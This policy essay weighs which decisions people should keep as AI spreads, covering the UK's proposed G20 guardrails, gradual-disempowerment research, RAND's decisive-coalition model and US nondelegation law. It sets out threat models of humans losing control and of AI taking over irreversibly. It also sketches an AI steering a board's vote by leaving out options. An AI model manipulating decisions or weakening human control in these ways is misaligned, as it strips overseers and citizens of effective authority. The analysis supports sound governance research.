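On 30 November 2026 the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and hopes to use the role to conclude a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by the Prime Minister's Office, sets out four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts should be able to check their work. The public should be confident that AI serves good purposes and is kept from bad actors.

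This matches the narrow reading of the 2017 opinion almost exactly. Burnham's "always" corresponds to the EESC's "at all times". He also shares the fear behind paragraph 3.42 of the opinion, that a machine could improve itself faster than people can follow, and he now thinks such a machine may be near. The guardrails do not address which tasks people should keep. A government could let reliable AI decide every benefits claim, parole hearing and budget and still comply, as long as someone could step in.

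Even the slogan "draw a line in the sand" has changed its meaning. In 2018 the EESC wanted to draw one, according to its English summary, to protect workers from machines that give them orders. Burnham wants to draw one between AI that people can still control and AI that they cannot.

Burnham faintly echoes the wide reading when he says that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments", and he specifies who should decide, which Muller never did. He also warns about AI development with little or no human involvement, which suggests a function that governments could reserve for people. A rule that people must direct research on new AI systems would belong on the list of reserved functions that the EESC never wrote, but the four guardrails don't go that far.

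The narrow reading may not be enough even on its own terms. The AI Security Institute (2026), the government body that tests advanced AI, had briefed Burnham in a letter dated 29 November. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems. If that is right, nobody can yet promise that people will be able to step in when such systems are running. The only sure way to keep control of one might then be not to build it, or to delay building it, which is a decision about if and when.

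The compact does not exist yet, and even an agreed text would probably be a political declaration without legal force, as G20 texts usually are. For now, Burnham is relying on requests that AI companies be transparent and accept independent testing. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) supports using the presidency to seek global guardrails against loss of control, but says Britain needs the support of the United States and China.

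## What does research on gradual disempowerment want reserved for humans?

Researchers who study gradual disempowerment want people to keep the final say over critical decisions in government, the armed forces, infrastructure and the economy, even where AI would do the work well. They are much less specific about which decisions these are. Their work is mostly about AI that does roughly what its owners ask, in a society that depends less and less on its people, while Burnham's guardrails deal with AI that people can no longer stop.

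*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) introduced the concept and made the fullest case for it. In April 2026, RAND, a US research organisation, published a mathematical model of how people lose influence over collective decisions. RAND recommended that policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in any group able to settle a high-stakes decision.

### Why institutions serve people

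The argument starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, though nothing guarantees this. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because the systems need human labour and thought. A company pays wages because it needs staff, and the staff spend their wages on things they want, so other companies make those things. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for more than a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP.

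Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook this unintended influence because nobody has seen an economy or state that could do without humans. If AI does most of the work more cheaply, deliberate influence weakens too. A strike doesn't threaten an employer who can replace the strikers immediately, and consumers without wages have less to spend. Institutions also reward some things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than human staff. For instance, a company that profits from addictive products would get better at making them.

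This can happen if managers and ministers just keep making choices that look sensible to them. It doesn't require an AI system that wants power or a sudden jump in AI capabilities. People might even grow richer while their share of influence shrinks, which the paper calls relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy.

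*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, argues that workers will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. Those teams might outcompete unaided people on efficiency while producing work that reflects human values less well. Important work would then drift away from what people want before AI had fully replaced anyone.

### A state that no longer needs its citizens

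The state is the clearest example of an institution that depends on people. Governments need taxpayers, so they have a reason to keep people educated and productive. They also need soldiers and police officers, who come from the population and can refuse an order. Even totalitarian states have needed people to staff their security forces. Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on Charles Tilly's work on how states developed, attribute much of the growth of public schooling and political rights to this dependence.

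Suppose a government raises €100 billion a year, €80 billion of it from taxes on people's work and spending. AI companies then grow until the government's revenue reaches €1,000 billion, while people still pay €80 billion. The share of the budget that a tax revolt could threaten has fallen from 80% to 8%, although nobody has lost a right. The government may go on treating people generously, but it has much less to lose if it stops.

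The closest existing parallel is the rentier state, which gets most of its income from oil or similar sources. Such a state can be less responsive to its citizens and can use the money to keep elites and the army loyal. The parallel is suggestive but far from conclusive. Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and remains a democracy, so institutions that predate the money can survive it. But Norway still taxes its people heavily and needs them to work, and a fully automated state would do neither.

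AI could also weaken the other ties. Autonomous weapons do not refuse orders on grounds of conscience, and good enough surveillance could stop a protest before it starts. In the legal system, politicians might still vote on every bill but rely on AI to tell them what to pass, how to word it and what existing law says. The US transport department's plan to draft rules with Gemini is a small step in this direction.

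David Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors, offered the monarchy as a precedent in an interview with Robert Wiblin, saying that the king begins with absolute power and ends up as a figurehead. This illustrates well how a ruler can keep formal authority after losing effective authority. But the English executed Charles I and drove James II abroad, so the monarchy is a weaker example of losing power without anyone noticing.

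### When one system has to rescue another

One of these systems can sometimes check another. For example, if people lose their wages, the state can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this moves the burden onto the state just as the state comes to need people less. Citizens would depend on a government they no longer fund. The benefits agency described earlier might then pay almost everybody, and a flaw in its eligibility rules could leave much of the country without money.

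Other remedies have similar problems. A government could regulate AI-made media to protect people from manipulation, but it would then have more control over what citizens read and believe. Voters could take more direct control of the government, but AI-made media that shaped their views would then have more influence over it. These connections can also work against the public. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence lawmakers and popular attitudes, and a company that profits from replacing people with AI could do the same.

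This is the most original part of the argument, and it matters for anyone drawing up a list of reserved functions, because keeping welfare decisions in human hands would do little if the law, the security forces and the media had all stopped depending on people. However, the paper mostly shows that these systems could weaken each other. They could also support each other, as they have at least sometimes done before, and it is hard to know in advance which effect would be stronger.

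### What Kulveit and colleagues would limit

Their proposals for holding back AI influence include:

- laws that require human oversight of critical decisions;
- limits on how far AI may act by itself in particular domains;
- restrictions on AI owning assets or taking part in markets;
- progressive taxes on AI-generated revenue, to redistribute money to people and subsidise human participation in key sectors.

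"Gradual Disempowerment" also calls for cultural norms that favour human agency. It doesn't specify which decisions are critical or which domains its proposals cover, so a legislator who supported the proposals would still have to list them.

The research's own argument creates a difficulty for mandatory oversight. Suppose a parliament reserves the use of force for human commanders. An order to fire on crowds across the country once needed the cooperation of thousands of soldiers. Now ten officers controlling autonomous units can carry it out. A human still has the final say, as the law requires, but the government needs to persuade only ten people. To keep the old check, the parliament would have to reserve much of the soldiering for humans, as well as the command.

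Subsidies for human participation come closer to this, because they keep many people in the work. But a government can stop paying people for jobs it doesn't need done, so they would depend on a state that doesn't depend on them. Limits on AI ownership would keep wealth with humans, though perhaps with very few of them.

The paper also proposes better measures of how much influence people still have. Economic measures could include AI's share of GDP, tracked separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. Political measures could include the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security forces, and whether democratic mechanisms still affect what governments do. The paper also suggests measuring the complexity of legislation, but this would be hard to interpret because tax codes were already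 complex long before AI.

Nobody has yet worked out what level of any of these measures should cause alarm. Kulveit and colleagues list the tipping points as a question for research. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people may lose control in steps too subtle to detect until they have ceded authority. It calls for more exploratory work to define gradual disempowerment clearly, even for military AI.

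Kulveit and colleagues expect their proposed limits to "serve mostly as stopgaps". Following any limit means giving up something valuable, and the more valuable it is, the stronger the incentive to get round the limit. A bank will probably comply if human approval costs it €1 million a year, but at €1 billion it has a reason to hire someone who approves whatever appears on the screen. Countries that adopt strict limits may also fall behind countries that don't. Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks highly of the paper, writes in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that he knows of no good proposed solution.

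For the longer term, the paper proposes strengthening people's influence through measures such as faster and more representative democratic processes, and AI delegates that would argue for a person's interests. These delegates are hard to reconcile with the limits, because a delegate quick enough to keep up with other AI systems could hardly wait for its owner to approve each step. The paper acknowledges that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, so part of the reason to reserve functions for humans is to allow time to develop one.

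### RAND's decisive coalitions

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions, to track the loss more exactly. A coalition is decisive if its agreement is enough to settle the matter. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any one member would stop it from being decisive.

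They propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, which is roughly how widely a group spreads the power to decide outcomes; the size of the minimal coalitions; and their composition, meaning who is in them. In the army example, the number of people whose cooperation the government needs falls from thousands to ten. The size metric would show this drop even though all ten are human.

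In the model, AI can reduce human agency in three ways. Under human disenfranchisement, fewer people hold decision-making roles. Under AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power, which changes who can form a decisive group. Under AI agenda control, people still decide, but AI shapes which options reach them.

In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. This condition alone is too broad to serve as a warning sign, because it fits both a human dictator and a committee of five people who must all agree, where only the whole committee can settle anything. An observer would also need to know who is in the coalition.

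RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview with Boudreaux, explains why it would be hard for people to regain power once AI was in charge. The AI systems would have to agree to give it back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and will never again have a realistic way to restore it. By that definition, a country could automate a great deal without being permanently disempowered, as long as it could take the work back.

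### Five voters and a human threshold

Suppose a five-member board decides by majority. Any three members are enough, so there are ten minimal coalitions. The table shows who is in those coalitions as AI systems replace the human members one at a time.

| Board | Three humans | Two humans, one AI | One human, two AIs | Three AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 humans | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 humans, 1 AI | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
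| 3 humans, 2 AIs | 1 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 humans, 3 AIs | 0 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| 1 human, 4 AIs | 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 |

An all-AI coalition can settle a vote only once three of the five members are AIs. But the first AI member already reduces the number of all-human minimal coalitions from ten to four. Anyone who watched only for an all-AI majority would see nothing wrong until the third replacement. Tracking the number and size of the minimal coalitions would not reveal the change here either, because there are always ten of them with three members each.

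Moon and Boudreaux suggest human participation thresholds in high-stakes domains such as the armed forces, essential infrastructure and democratic government. Each threshold would reflect what the domain needs for its decisions to be legitimate and reversible. On a board of two humans and three AIs, a rule that every decisive coalition must include a human removes the all-AI coalition. Of the nine that remain, six contain only one human.

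Suppose the three AIs all favour a bad proposal, and each human independently has a 30% chance of falling for it. Without a threshold, the proposal always passes. If it needs support from at least one of the two humans, it passes 51% of the time (1 − 0.7²). If it needs support from both, it passes 9% of the time (0.3²). Requiring the second human therefore reduces the risk almost as much as requiring the first (42 percentage points compared with 49).

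Even the stricter rule gives people only a veto. Two humans on a board of five can block a proposal, but they cannot pass one without an AI's vote, including one to replace the AI members with people. To keep that option open, a board would need a separate rule letting its human members reverse the arrangement by themselves.

RAND recommends that organisations test their reversibility capacity, meaning whether they could return a function from AI to people. To have this capacity, they must keep the necessary human expertise, institutional knowledge and means of deliberation. RAND also recommends that governments and organisations track the composition of decisive coalitions over time, and suggests that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could treat this composition as a dimension of AI risk.

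### Who chooses the options?

A threshold does little against agenda control. Suppose all five members are human again, and they must close a budget gap by raising taxes, cutting pensions or borrowing. Two members prefer taxes, then cuts, then borrowing. Two prefer cuts, then borrowing, then taxes. The fifth prefers borrowing, then taxes, then cuts. In a vote between two options, taxes beat cuts by 3 to 2, cuts beat borrowing by 4 to 1, and borrowing beats taxes by 3 to 2.

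An AI system that prepares the papers can then produce any of the three results by leaving out one option. Taxes win if it leaves out borrowing, cuts win if it leaves out taxes, and borrowing wins if it leaves out cuts. Every vote is free and every voter is human, so checking who took part would reveal nothing wrong.

Preferences are not always cyclical like this, and human civil servants have long chosen which options ministers see. But AI could do the same for thousands of organisations at once, and its choices would be correlated if many of them bought the same system. In RAND's interview, Boudreaux calls agenda control the subtlest of the three routes, because people would not know about the options that AI had excluded. To guard against it, a reserved function would have to include deciding which alternatives to consider.

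Boudreaux would also track how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks one system handles. Multi-year trends in these measures could be informative, although a low override rate may only mean that the recommendations are good. RAND is developing "agency audits" that governments, companies and researchers could use to assess how a new AI model might affect human decision-making.

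The model is easiest to apply to a committee with a fixed list of voters. In a ministry, dozens of people may draft a policy, advise on it, delay it or quietly ignore it, and it is often unclear whose agreement was decisive. An analyst who counts only the minister's signature will conclude that humans are fully in charge, even if AI systems have taken over much of the other work.

### Would people let it happen?

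Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that society would accept gradual disempowerment without resistance. He mainly objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that worsens disempowerment but leave out feedback that slows it. People notice what is happening, argue about what it means and organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. More recently, unions in creative industries have bargained and gone on strike over AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the machine-breakers were.

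Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has stronger labour protection than the United States, and the Communist Party can control how AI spreads in China, so a single worldwide path to disempowerment seems unlikely to him. He thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could provoke a "social singularity", a reaction strong enough to redirect AI development, perhaps before such AI exists, and this could help prevent disempowerment.

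Kulveit had already answered a version of this objection in *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, an essay based on his conversations about the paper. When he argues that people will lose economic power, someone says that the state will redistribute wealth. When he argues that the state will lose its reasons to care about people, someone says that culture and democratic institutions will restrain it. Each answer is reasonable but relies on a system that is also losing its need for people.

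The same reply works against much of Jedlička's evidence. A strike by screenwriters hurts a studio because the studio needs scripts. If it can get equally good scripts elsewhere for almost nothing, the strike does it little harm. Jedlička makes a good case that the process would not be smooth, but he concedes that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived, that a suppressed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that some paths may still end in disempowerment.

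His strongest point is that people may react while they still have leverage, which favours reserving functions early. On the five-member board, three humans can adopt a participation threshold by themselves, but once there are only two, they need an AI to agree.

### Humans in general, or a few of them?

Tom Davidson makes a different objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. If AI does all the work and does what its owners want, the profits still go to human owners. Most people might lose their influence, but he sees little reason for presidents and the heads of AI companies to lose theirs, since truthful AI advisers could warn them in time. He guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

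If he is right, reserving a function for "a human" is not enough, because one man commanding an automated army could satisfy any rule that a person must be present. The law would also have to specify how many people must agree, who appoints them and who can remove them.

Davidson also argues that handing decisions to AI could be good for people if it is better motivated and more competent than they are, and that refusing could be a grave mistake. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly allows that humanity could keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. Someone who hires an excellent doctor gives up some control over her treatment but gains control over her health. On this view, a participation threshold is the wrong measure because it tracks how many people take part in decisions and not whether they get what they want.

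In his essay, Kulveit asks whom such an AI would be aligned to. Companies and governments will build the most capable systems, and by then weaker AI will already have changed those institutions. Citizens usually can't dismiss the system that advises the finance ministry the way a patient can dismiss a doctor. This is a gap in Davidson's case, but it doesn't show that human officials would serve citizens better. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* raises this objection to Kulveit and colleagues, whose framework assumes that institutions are aligned well enough with people today to correct themselves. If they aren't, there is less value in keeping officials in their posts.

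Davidson would also wait and deal with problems as they appear, with better evidence and AI to help. That is sensible for losses people can notice and reverse, but much riskier for agenda control, which may produce no visible problem.

### Proposals that name functions

Some other proposals are more specific about what to reserve. Engin and colleagues' Non-Delegable Core consists of decisions that determine fundamental rights, exercise coercive power, have irreversible consequences or require moral judgement in context. They want a human to take part in making each decision, and continuous monitoring for harm that no single decision would reveal. The categories are still broad. Officials could disagree in good faith, for example, about whether stopping a family's food aid is irreversible, since the agency can repay the money later but the family may have gone hungry by then.

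*Human-controllable AI* (2025) sorts tasks by risk. For high-risk operations, such as controlling surgical robots or deploying autonomous weapons, it would allow AI only as a support tool and leave the final decision to people. It would also have people decide what goals an AI system should pursue, for example in medical diagnosis or in court. This would give people authority much earlier than if they only signed off on the output.

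A policy report from the Australian National University (ANU, 2025) covers one function, the decision to go to war. It warns that AI could displace human judgement and contribute to unintended escalation, and that leaders may stop using and maintaining their own expertise. If nobody can explain how a system reached its advice, the decision to fight may also lose legitimacy at home and abroad. A head of government could keep the sole right to declare war and still face all of these problems, because each arises before the decision is made.

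Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, would require human deliberation for "high-impact governance choices", but does not specify which choices count. He argues that people lose the ability to deliberate if they don't practise it, and he accepts slower, less efficient government to preserve that ability. He would also protect the budgets of institutions that work on preventing future crises, and limit corporate political speech to keep economic power from turning into political power. In his simulations, weaker measures such as procedures for contesting decisions only delay an irreversible loss of human capacity, from 15–20 years to 25–35. These figures depend on the model's assumptions and are not a forecast.

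In AI companies, the decisions reserved for humans could include whether to take a risky step. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) finds it unclear which consequential decisions these companies commit to keeping in human hands. It proposes a transparency standard under which they would disclose which go/no-go decisions they reserve for people, how they ensure that the people approving them can judge independently, and when AI agents have overstepped those limits. The standard would not by itself require companies to reserve any decisions, though it would show if a company reserved none.

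*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) asks what to reserve for humans when AI systems help govern other AI systems. It bases its answer on US administrative law, under which Congress can delegate power to agencies only within limits. It would let lawmakers delegate to AI for specific and limited purposes, require the AI to give reasons and consider public comments, and perhaps make some areas non-delegable.

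## Which government functions were already reserved before AI?

US law kept some government functions from private contractors before anyone proposed keeping functions from AI. Federal employees must command troops, control prosecutions, set foreign policy and decide what regulations say. The Constitution also limits how far Congress can delegate its lawmaking power to government agencies, and how far the government can delegate its powers to private parties. These rules are a useful precedent for a list of functions that people must keep, but they have a mixed record, and the people who wrote them assumed that humans would do the work.

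### What contractors may not do

US law calls work reserved for federal employees an "inherently governmental function". The *Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998* defines this as a function "so intimately related to the public interest as to require performance" by federal employees. That wording is nearly circular, but the Act also describes the activities it covers. These include activities that require discretion in applying federal authority, or value judgments in making decisions for the government, including judgments about money and entitlements. They also include interpreting and carrying out the law in ways that significantly affect a private person's life, liberty or property. The definition normally excludes gathering information, giving advice, and routine internal work such as handling the post. A contractor may therefore recommend whether a disabled person should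 get a pension, but a federal employee must make the decision.

For years agencies also used a second definition, which came from Circular A-76, a policy of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) on competitions between government staff and private firms for the same work. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, presents both definitions in *Inherently Governmental Functions and Department of Defense Operations*. In *Definitions of “Inherently Governmental Function” in Federal Procurement Law and Guidance*, it reports a worry that having several definitions had let contractors do work that belonged to government staff.

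Congress told OMB to produce a single definition of "inherently governmental function". OMB's Office of Federal Procurement Policy chose the FAIR Act's wording in *Policy Letter 11-01, Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* (2011). The office first addressed the letter only to civilian agencies, then corrected this in February 2012. The correction mattered because the letter's list of 24 reserved functions includes combat.

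Besides combat and military command, the list includes criminal investigations, budget policy, hiring federal staff, awarding contracts, approving licences, and hearings on eligibility for government programmes. Some of its distinctions are odd. Federal employees must draft an agency's replies to letters from Congress, but a contractor may help draft a regulation that binds millions of people, as long as an official determines its content.

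### The discretion test

If a function is not on the list, an agency applies two tests and reserves the function if it meets either one. Under the test based on the nature of the work, a function that exercises sovereign power, such as arresting a person or sentencing someone to prison, is reserved however little judgement it takes.

The other test concerns discretion. A function is reserved if performing it commits the government to one course of action when others exist, unless existing rules already limit the choice to a specified range and subject it to meaningful oversight. For example, an agency may let a contractor sell surplus trucks for between $8,000 and $10,000 each, but officials still decide which trucks the government no longer needs and on what terms to sell them.

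The Office of Federal Procurement Policy saw that an official could satisfy this test on paper just by signing, so it required the official's review to be meaningful. The review is a "rubber stamp" if the government depends completely on the contractor's superior knowledge and cannot weigh alternatives. A contractor's work also must not be so close to the final product that it "effectively" pre-empts the official's decision. Agencies must consider whether time pressure would limit their power of approval. If it would, they may be able to keep control only by doing the work themselves.

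In the terms used earlier, the office wanted officials to have effective as well as formal authority. If a contractor had written the US transport department's 20-minute draft regulations, an official who only proofread them would probably not have met this standard.

Some commenters on the draft letter wanted a further "principal-agent" test, under which agencies would reserve work if the difficulty of controlling outsiders would create serious risks. The office declined because it expected the test to identify much the same functions and to cause confusion. That judgement was reasonable for contractors, whom agencies can sue or replace, but it is less convincing for AI, because two systems doing the same job may differ greatly in how well anyone can predict or check them.

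### Closely associated and critical functions

The office calls another group of functions "closely associated" with the reserved ones. These include analysing policy options, preparing budget figures and supporting the development of regulations. Contractors may do this work, but agencies must first give special consideration to using their own employees. An agency that hires a contractor must assign enough qualified staff to manage the contract, limit the contractor's discretion and guard against conflicts of interest. It must also make clear which work is the contractor's if the public might mistake it for the government's.

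A function is critical if an agency needs it to carry out and keep control of its mission. For example, the letter lists analysing which parts of tax law are most burdensome as a critical function for the office that represents taxpayers within the tax service. Contractors can do much of this work too, but the agency must keep enough employees with the training and expertise to understand what it needs, formulate alternatives, manage the work, and carry on if the contractor defaults.

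An agency monitors closely associated work so that a contractor's advice doesn't turn into a decision. It monitors critical functions so that it keeps the ability to run itself, which it could lose even if its officials still made every decision. The office refused to publish a list of critical functions because a function can be critical in one agency and peripheral in another.

About 30,000 people sent a form letter asking the government to reserve both categories outright. The office refused because this would have cut agencies off from outside expertise, including the research centres that do much of their engineering and analysis.

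### How well the reservation held

The policy letter responded to failures in how the government used contractors. In March 2009 President Obama wrote that the line between reserved and commercial work had become blurred, and that this may have led contractors to perform inherently governmental functions and the government to rely on them too much. The office's review drew on reports by the Government Accountability Office (the auditor for Congress), a commission on wartime contracting, agency inspectors general and others. It found that agencies faced a greater risk of losing control of their missions when they contracted for professional and technical services, where spending had grown disproportionately.

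These are findings of risk and overreliance, and the letter gives no count of contracts under which contractors did work reserved for government. The food aid failures that USDA reported are a more definite case, since federal law clearly assigned that work to civil servants.

The most notorious case involved work that was not clearly reserved for government. In September 2007, Blackwater guards protecting American diplomats killed 17 Iraqi civilians in Nisour Square in Baghdad. Guarding a convoy may look like routine security, but it can turn into combat if someone opens fire. Many of those who thought the draft list was too narrow wanted it to include private security. The final version reserved combat, as well as security operations that, in an official's judgment, could easily become combat.

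The FAIR Act's design was part of the weakness. Agencies must publish a yearly list of work done by their own employees that is *not* inherently governmental, so that private firms can compete for it. According to the Department of Energy's *Fair Act Inventory*, agencies also inventory their inherently governmental activities, but only those that federal employees perform. A contractor who had gradually taken on reserved work would appear on neither list. Congress later required separate inventories of service contracts.

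Firms, trade associations, government staff who might bid for the work, and their unions can challenge an entry on the FAIR Act list, but a person whose pension depends on the work cannot. She cannot enforce the policy letter in court either, because it states that it creates no enforceable rights.

The executive branch can also revise much of this without Congress. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook, covers inherently governmental functions in subpart 7.5, which the law firm Schwabe sets out in *Part 7* (2025). Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two* reports that officials are rewriting the whole rulebook and have proposed a new Part 7. The FAIR Act's definition is set by statute, so only Congress can change it.

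### From Congress to the agencies

The Constitution grants all federal legislative power to Congress. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress cannot give that power away, but it can let agencies fill in the details of a law. Since 1928 the Supreme Court has allowed this if Congress supplies an "intelligible principle", meaning that it makes clear the general policy the agency must pursue and the limits of the agency's authority.

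The nondelegation doctrine is easy to satisfy. Courts have upheld instructions to set "fair and equitable" prices or to act in the public interest, and the Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only a couple of times, all during the New Deal of the 1930s. Still, Congress could not give all its power to the president. Courts also presume that Congress has not given an agency the power to make rules of great economic or political importance unless it clearly says so.

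### From the government to private parties

A stricter doctrine applies when Congress delegates power to a private party. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court reviewed a law that let the largest coal producers agree on wages and hours with miners and bind the rest of the industry. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it gave power over smaller producers to their competitors. Congress amended the law so that boards of producers would only propose prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change. The Court accepted this version in 1940.

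The latest major ruling is the Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) makes telecoms companies pay into a fund that subsidises service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. A private non-profit company projects the fund's costs and adds up the industry's expected revenue. The FCC divides the costs by the revenue to get the rate every company must pay. For the first quarter of 2022, the rate was 25.2% of expected revenue.

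Consumers' Research, an advocacy group, argued that Congress had given away its power to the FCC, and that the FCC had then given its own power to the private company. The Court rejected both claims by 6 votes to 3. It rejected the first because Congress had given the FCC enough guidance by telling it to raise a "sufficient" amount for services described in some detail. It rejected the second because the FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget, and can revise its projections before setting the rate. The company also may not make policy and must ask the FCC what any unclear rule means.

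The challengers also said that the FCC rubber-stamped the figures. The Court replied that it was enough that the figures could not take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given". It added that a low rejection rate is hard to interpret, because the FCC might not be paying attention, the two bodies might settle their differences informally beforehand, or the task might be too narrow to leave much to dispute.

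The courts' position differs sharply from the procurement office's view of rubber stamps. Courts will enforce a requirement of formal authority over a private helper, but the requirement of effective authority is in a policy letter that nobody can enforce in court.

Judges disagree about whether an agency has enough control over a private body when the body acts first and the agency reviews its actions later. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) describes two rulings on a private authority that polices horse racing under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The authority can investigate and fine people without prior approval, and its penalties take effect immediately unless a judge or the FTC suspends them. One federal appeals court held that later review did not make the authority subordinate to the FTC. Another thought the FTC's powers were sufficient,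 at least to save the law from being struck down as a whole. In September 2026 both sides were waiting to hear whether the Supreme Court would take the cases.

The dispute matters for any system that acts before a person reviews its decision. For example, a benefits agency might let a company's software stop payments immediately and have an official consider appeals. Under the stricter court's reasoning, the official's review would come too late.

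### The case that machines can satisfy these doctrines

In *Regulating by Robot*, Coglianese and Lehr (2017) made the best-known argument that US law can already accommodate government by algorithm. They saw little difficulty with software that only informs an official's judgement, and concentrated on software that determines the outcome of an individual case or the content of a rule.

Their argument about Congress and the agencies is that if courts accept a goal as vague as the public interest, they should also accept one precise enough to compute. A machine-learning system needs such a goal, called an objective function, which states mathematically what the system should maximise.

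Coglianese and Lehr give the example of the agency that regulates safety at work. Its officials would write several possible rules, and software would simulate how employers respond to each and select the one that scored best on the agency's objective. Suppose one rule would prevent 10 deaths at a cost of $50 million, and a stricter one would prevent 14 at a cost of $110 million. If the objective values each death prevented at $10 million, the milder rule scores higher, with a net benefit of $50 million against $30 million. At $20 million per death prevented, the stricter rule scores higher, with $170 million against $150 million. Whoever chooses the value of a life therefore largely makes the decision. That choice is a value judgment of the kind the FAIR Act reserves, and Coglianese and Lehr expected officials to make it.

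They also argued that delegating to a machine differs from delegating to a private company. The coal producers had interests of their own, whereas an algorithm is built to pursue what officials specify. Officials can reject its output, change it or "pull the plug". They compared algorithms to measuring instruments. Nobody thinks food inspectors give away their authority when they rely on a thermometer, and a court had allowed the FCC to rely on a private firm's measurements of radio audiences.

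Coglianese and Lehr conceded that in high-speed settings, such as rules that adjust to financial markets in real time, officials might be unable to check each output before it took effect. Officials could still change the system afterwards, but Coglianese and Lehr accepted that demanding more than that might sometimes be reasonable.

Individual benefits decisions raise a separate issue, the constitutional right to due process. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that welfare recipients must be able to appear in person before the official who decides whether to end their benefits. This ruling is about as close as US constitutional law comes to reserving a benefits decision for a human. Coglianese and Lehr acknowledged that it might still rule out machine learning for state welfare.

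In a later case on disability benefits, the Court weighed the person's interest, the risk of error and the cost to the government. It accepted a procedure that relied on paperwork, in which appeals overturned 3.3% of decisions. Coglianese and Lehr thought courts would presumably accept an algorithm with an error rate below 5%. But they warned that reversals undercount errors, because many people never appeal. If 100 of every 1,000 refusals are wrong and only a third of those people appeal successfully, the reversal rate is about 3.3% but the true error rate is 10%. An algorithm with a measured error rate of 8% would then look worse than the existing system even though it made fewer mistakes.

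Coglianese (2021) suggested in *Administrative Law in the Automated State* that responsible automation might serve expertise and democratic accountability better than current practice does.

### What has changed since 2017

Coglianese and Lehr's argument on the narrow legal question has become harder to rebut. In the 2025 ruling, the court accepted an agency's approval without examining how carefully the agency had given it, and an agency could easily approve an algorithm's output in the same way.

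They expected courts to defer to an agency that read "the Secretary shall decide" as allowing the Secretary to use an algorithm. The Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024, so judges would now interpret the statute for themselves.

Coglianese and Lehr assumed that people would write the possible rules and that software could not draft a whole rule. Today an official can get a draft from a general-purpose language model in minutes. Her instruction may well be as intelligible as "act in the public interest", but she did not set the objective the developer used to train the model, and she may not know which alternatives the draft leaves out. The premise that officials specify everything important therefore does not hold for such systems.

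The point about self-interest is also weaker, because although an algorithm may have no interests, the company that trains it does. The US transport department planned to write regulations with Google's Gemini model, and it also regulates the self-driving cars of Waymo, which Google's parent company controls. Nothing suggests that this conflict of interest has influenced any draft, but it is the sort that troubled the Court in 1936.

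A language model is also not much like a thermometer, because there is no correct answer against which to test its draft of a regulation. Two thermometers in the same cold store should agree, and an inspector can test either one in iced water.

Some recent writers treat AI more like an agent that needs supervision. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) applies principal-agent theory, which studies how to get someone else to act on your behalf, to governments that use AI. The theory can work even if the software has no intentions. But it assumes that the principal, here the government, can set the terms. Most deep-learning systems are opaque, and governments determine who is accountable for them only "in principle".

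Nicholas Caputo, in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, compares AI systems to expert agencies, which know more than the legislators and judges who oversee them and may drift from their purpose. Judges often cannot tell whether an agency's technical decision is right, so they check whether it considered the evidence and gave its true reasons, and they reject justifications invented afterwards. Caputo would require the same of AI. For instance, an AI system could propose the level of danger at which a company must evaluate a new model, but an accountable person might still have to accept or reject the proposal.

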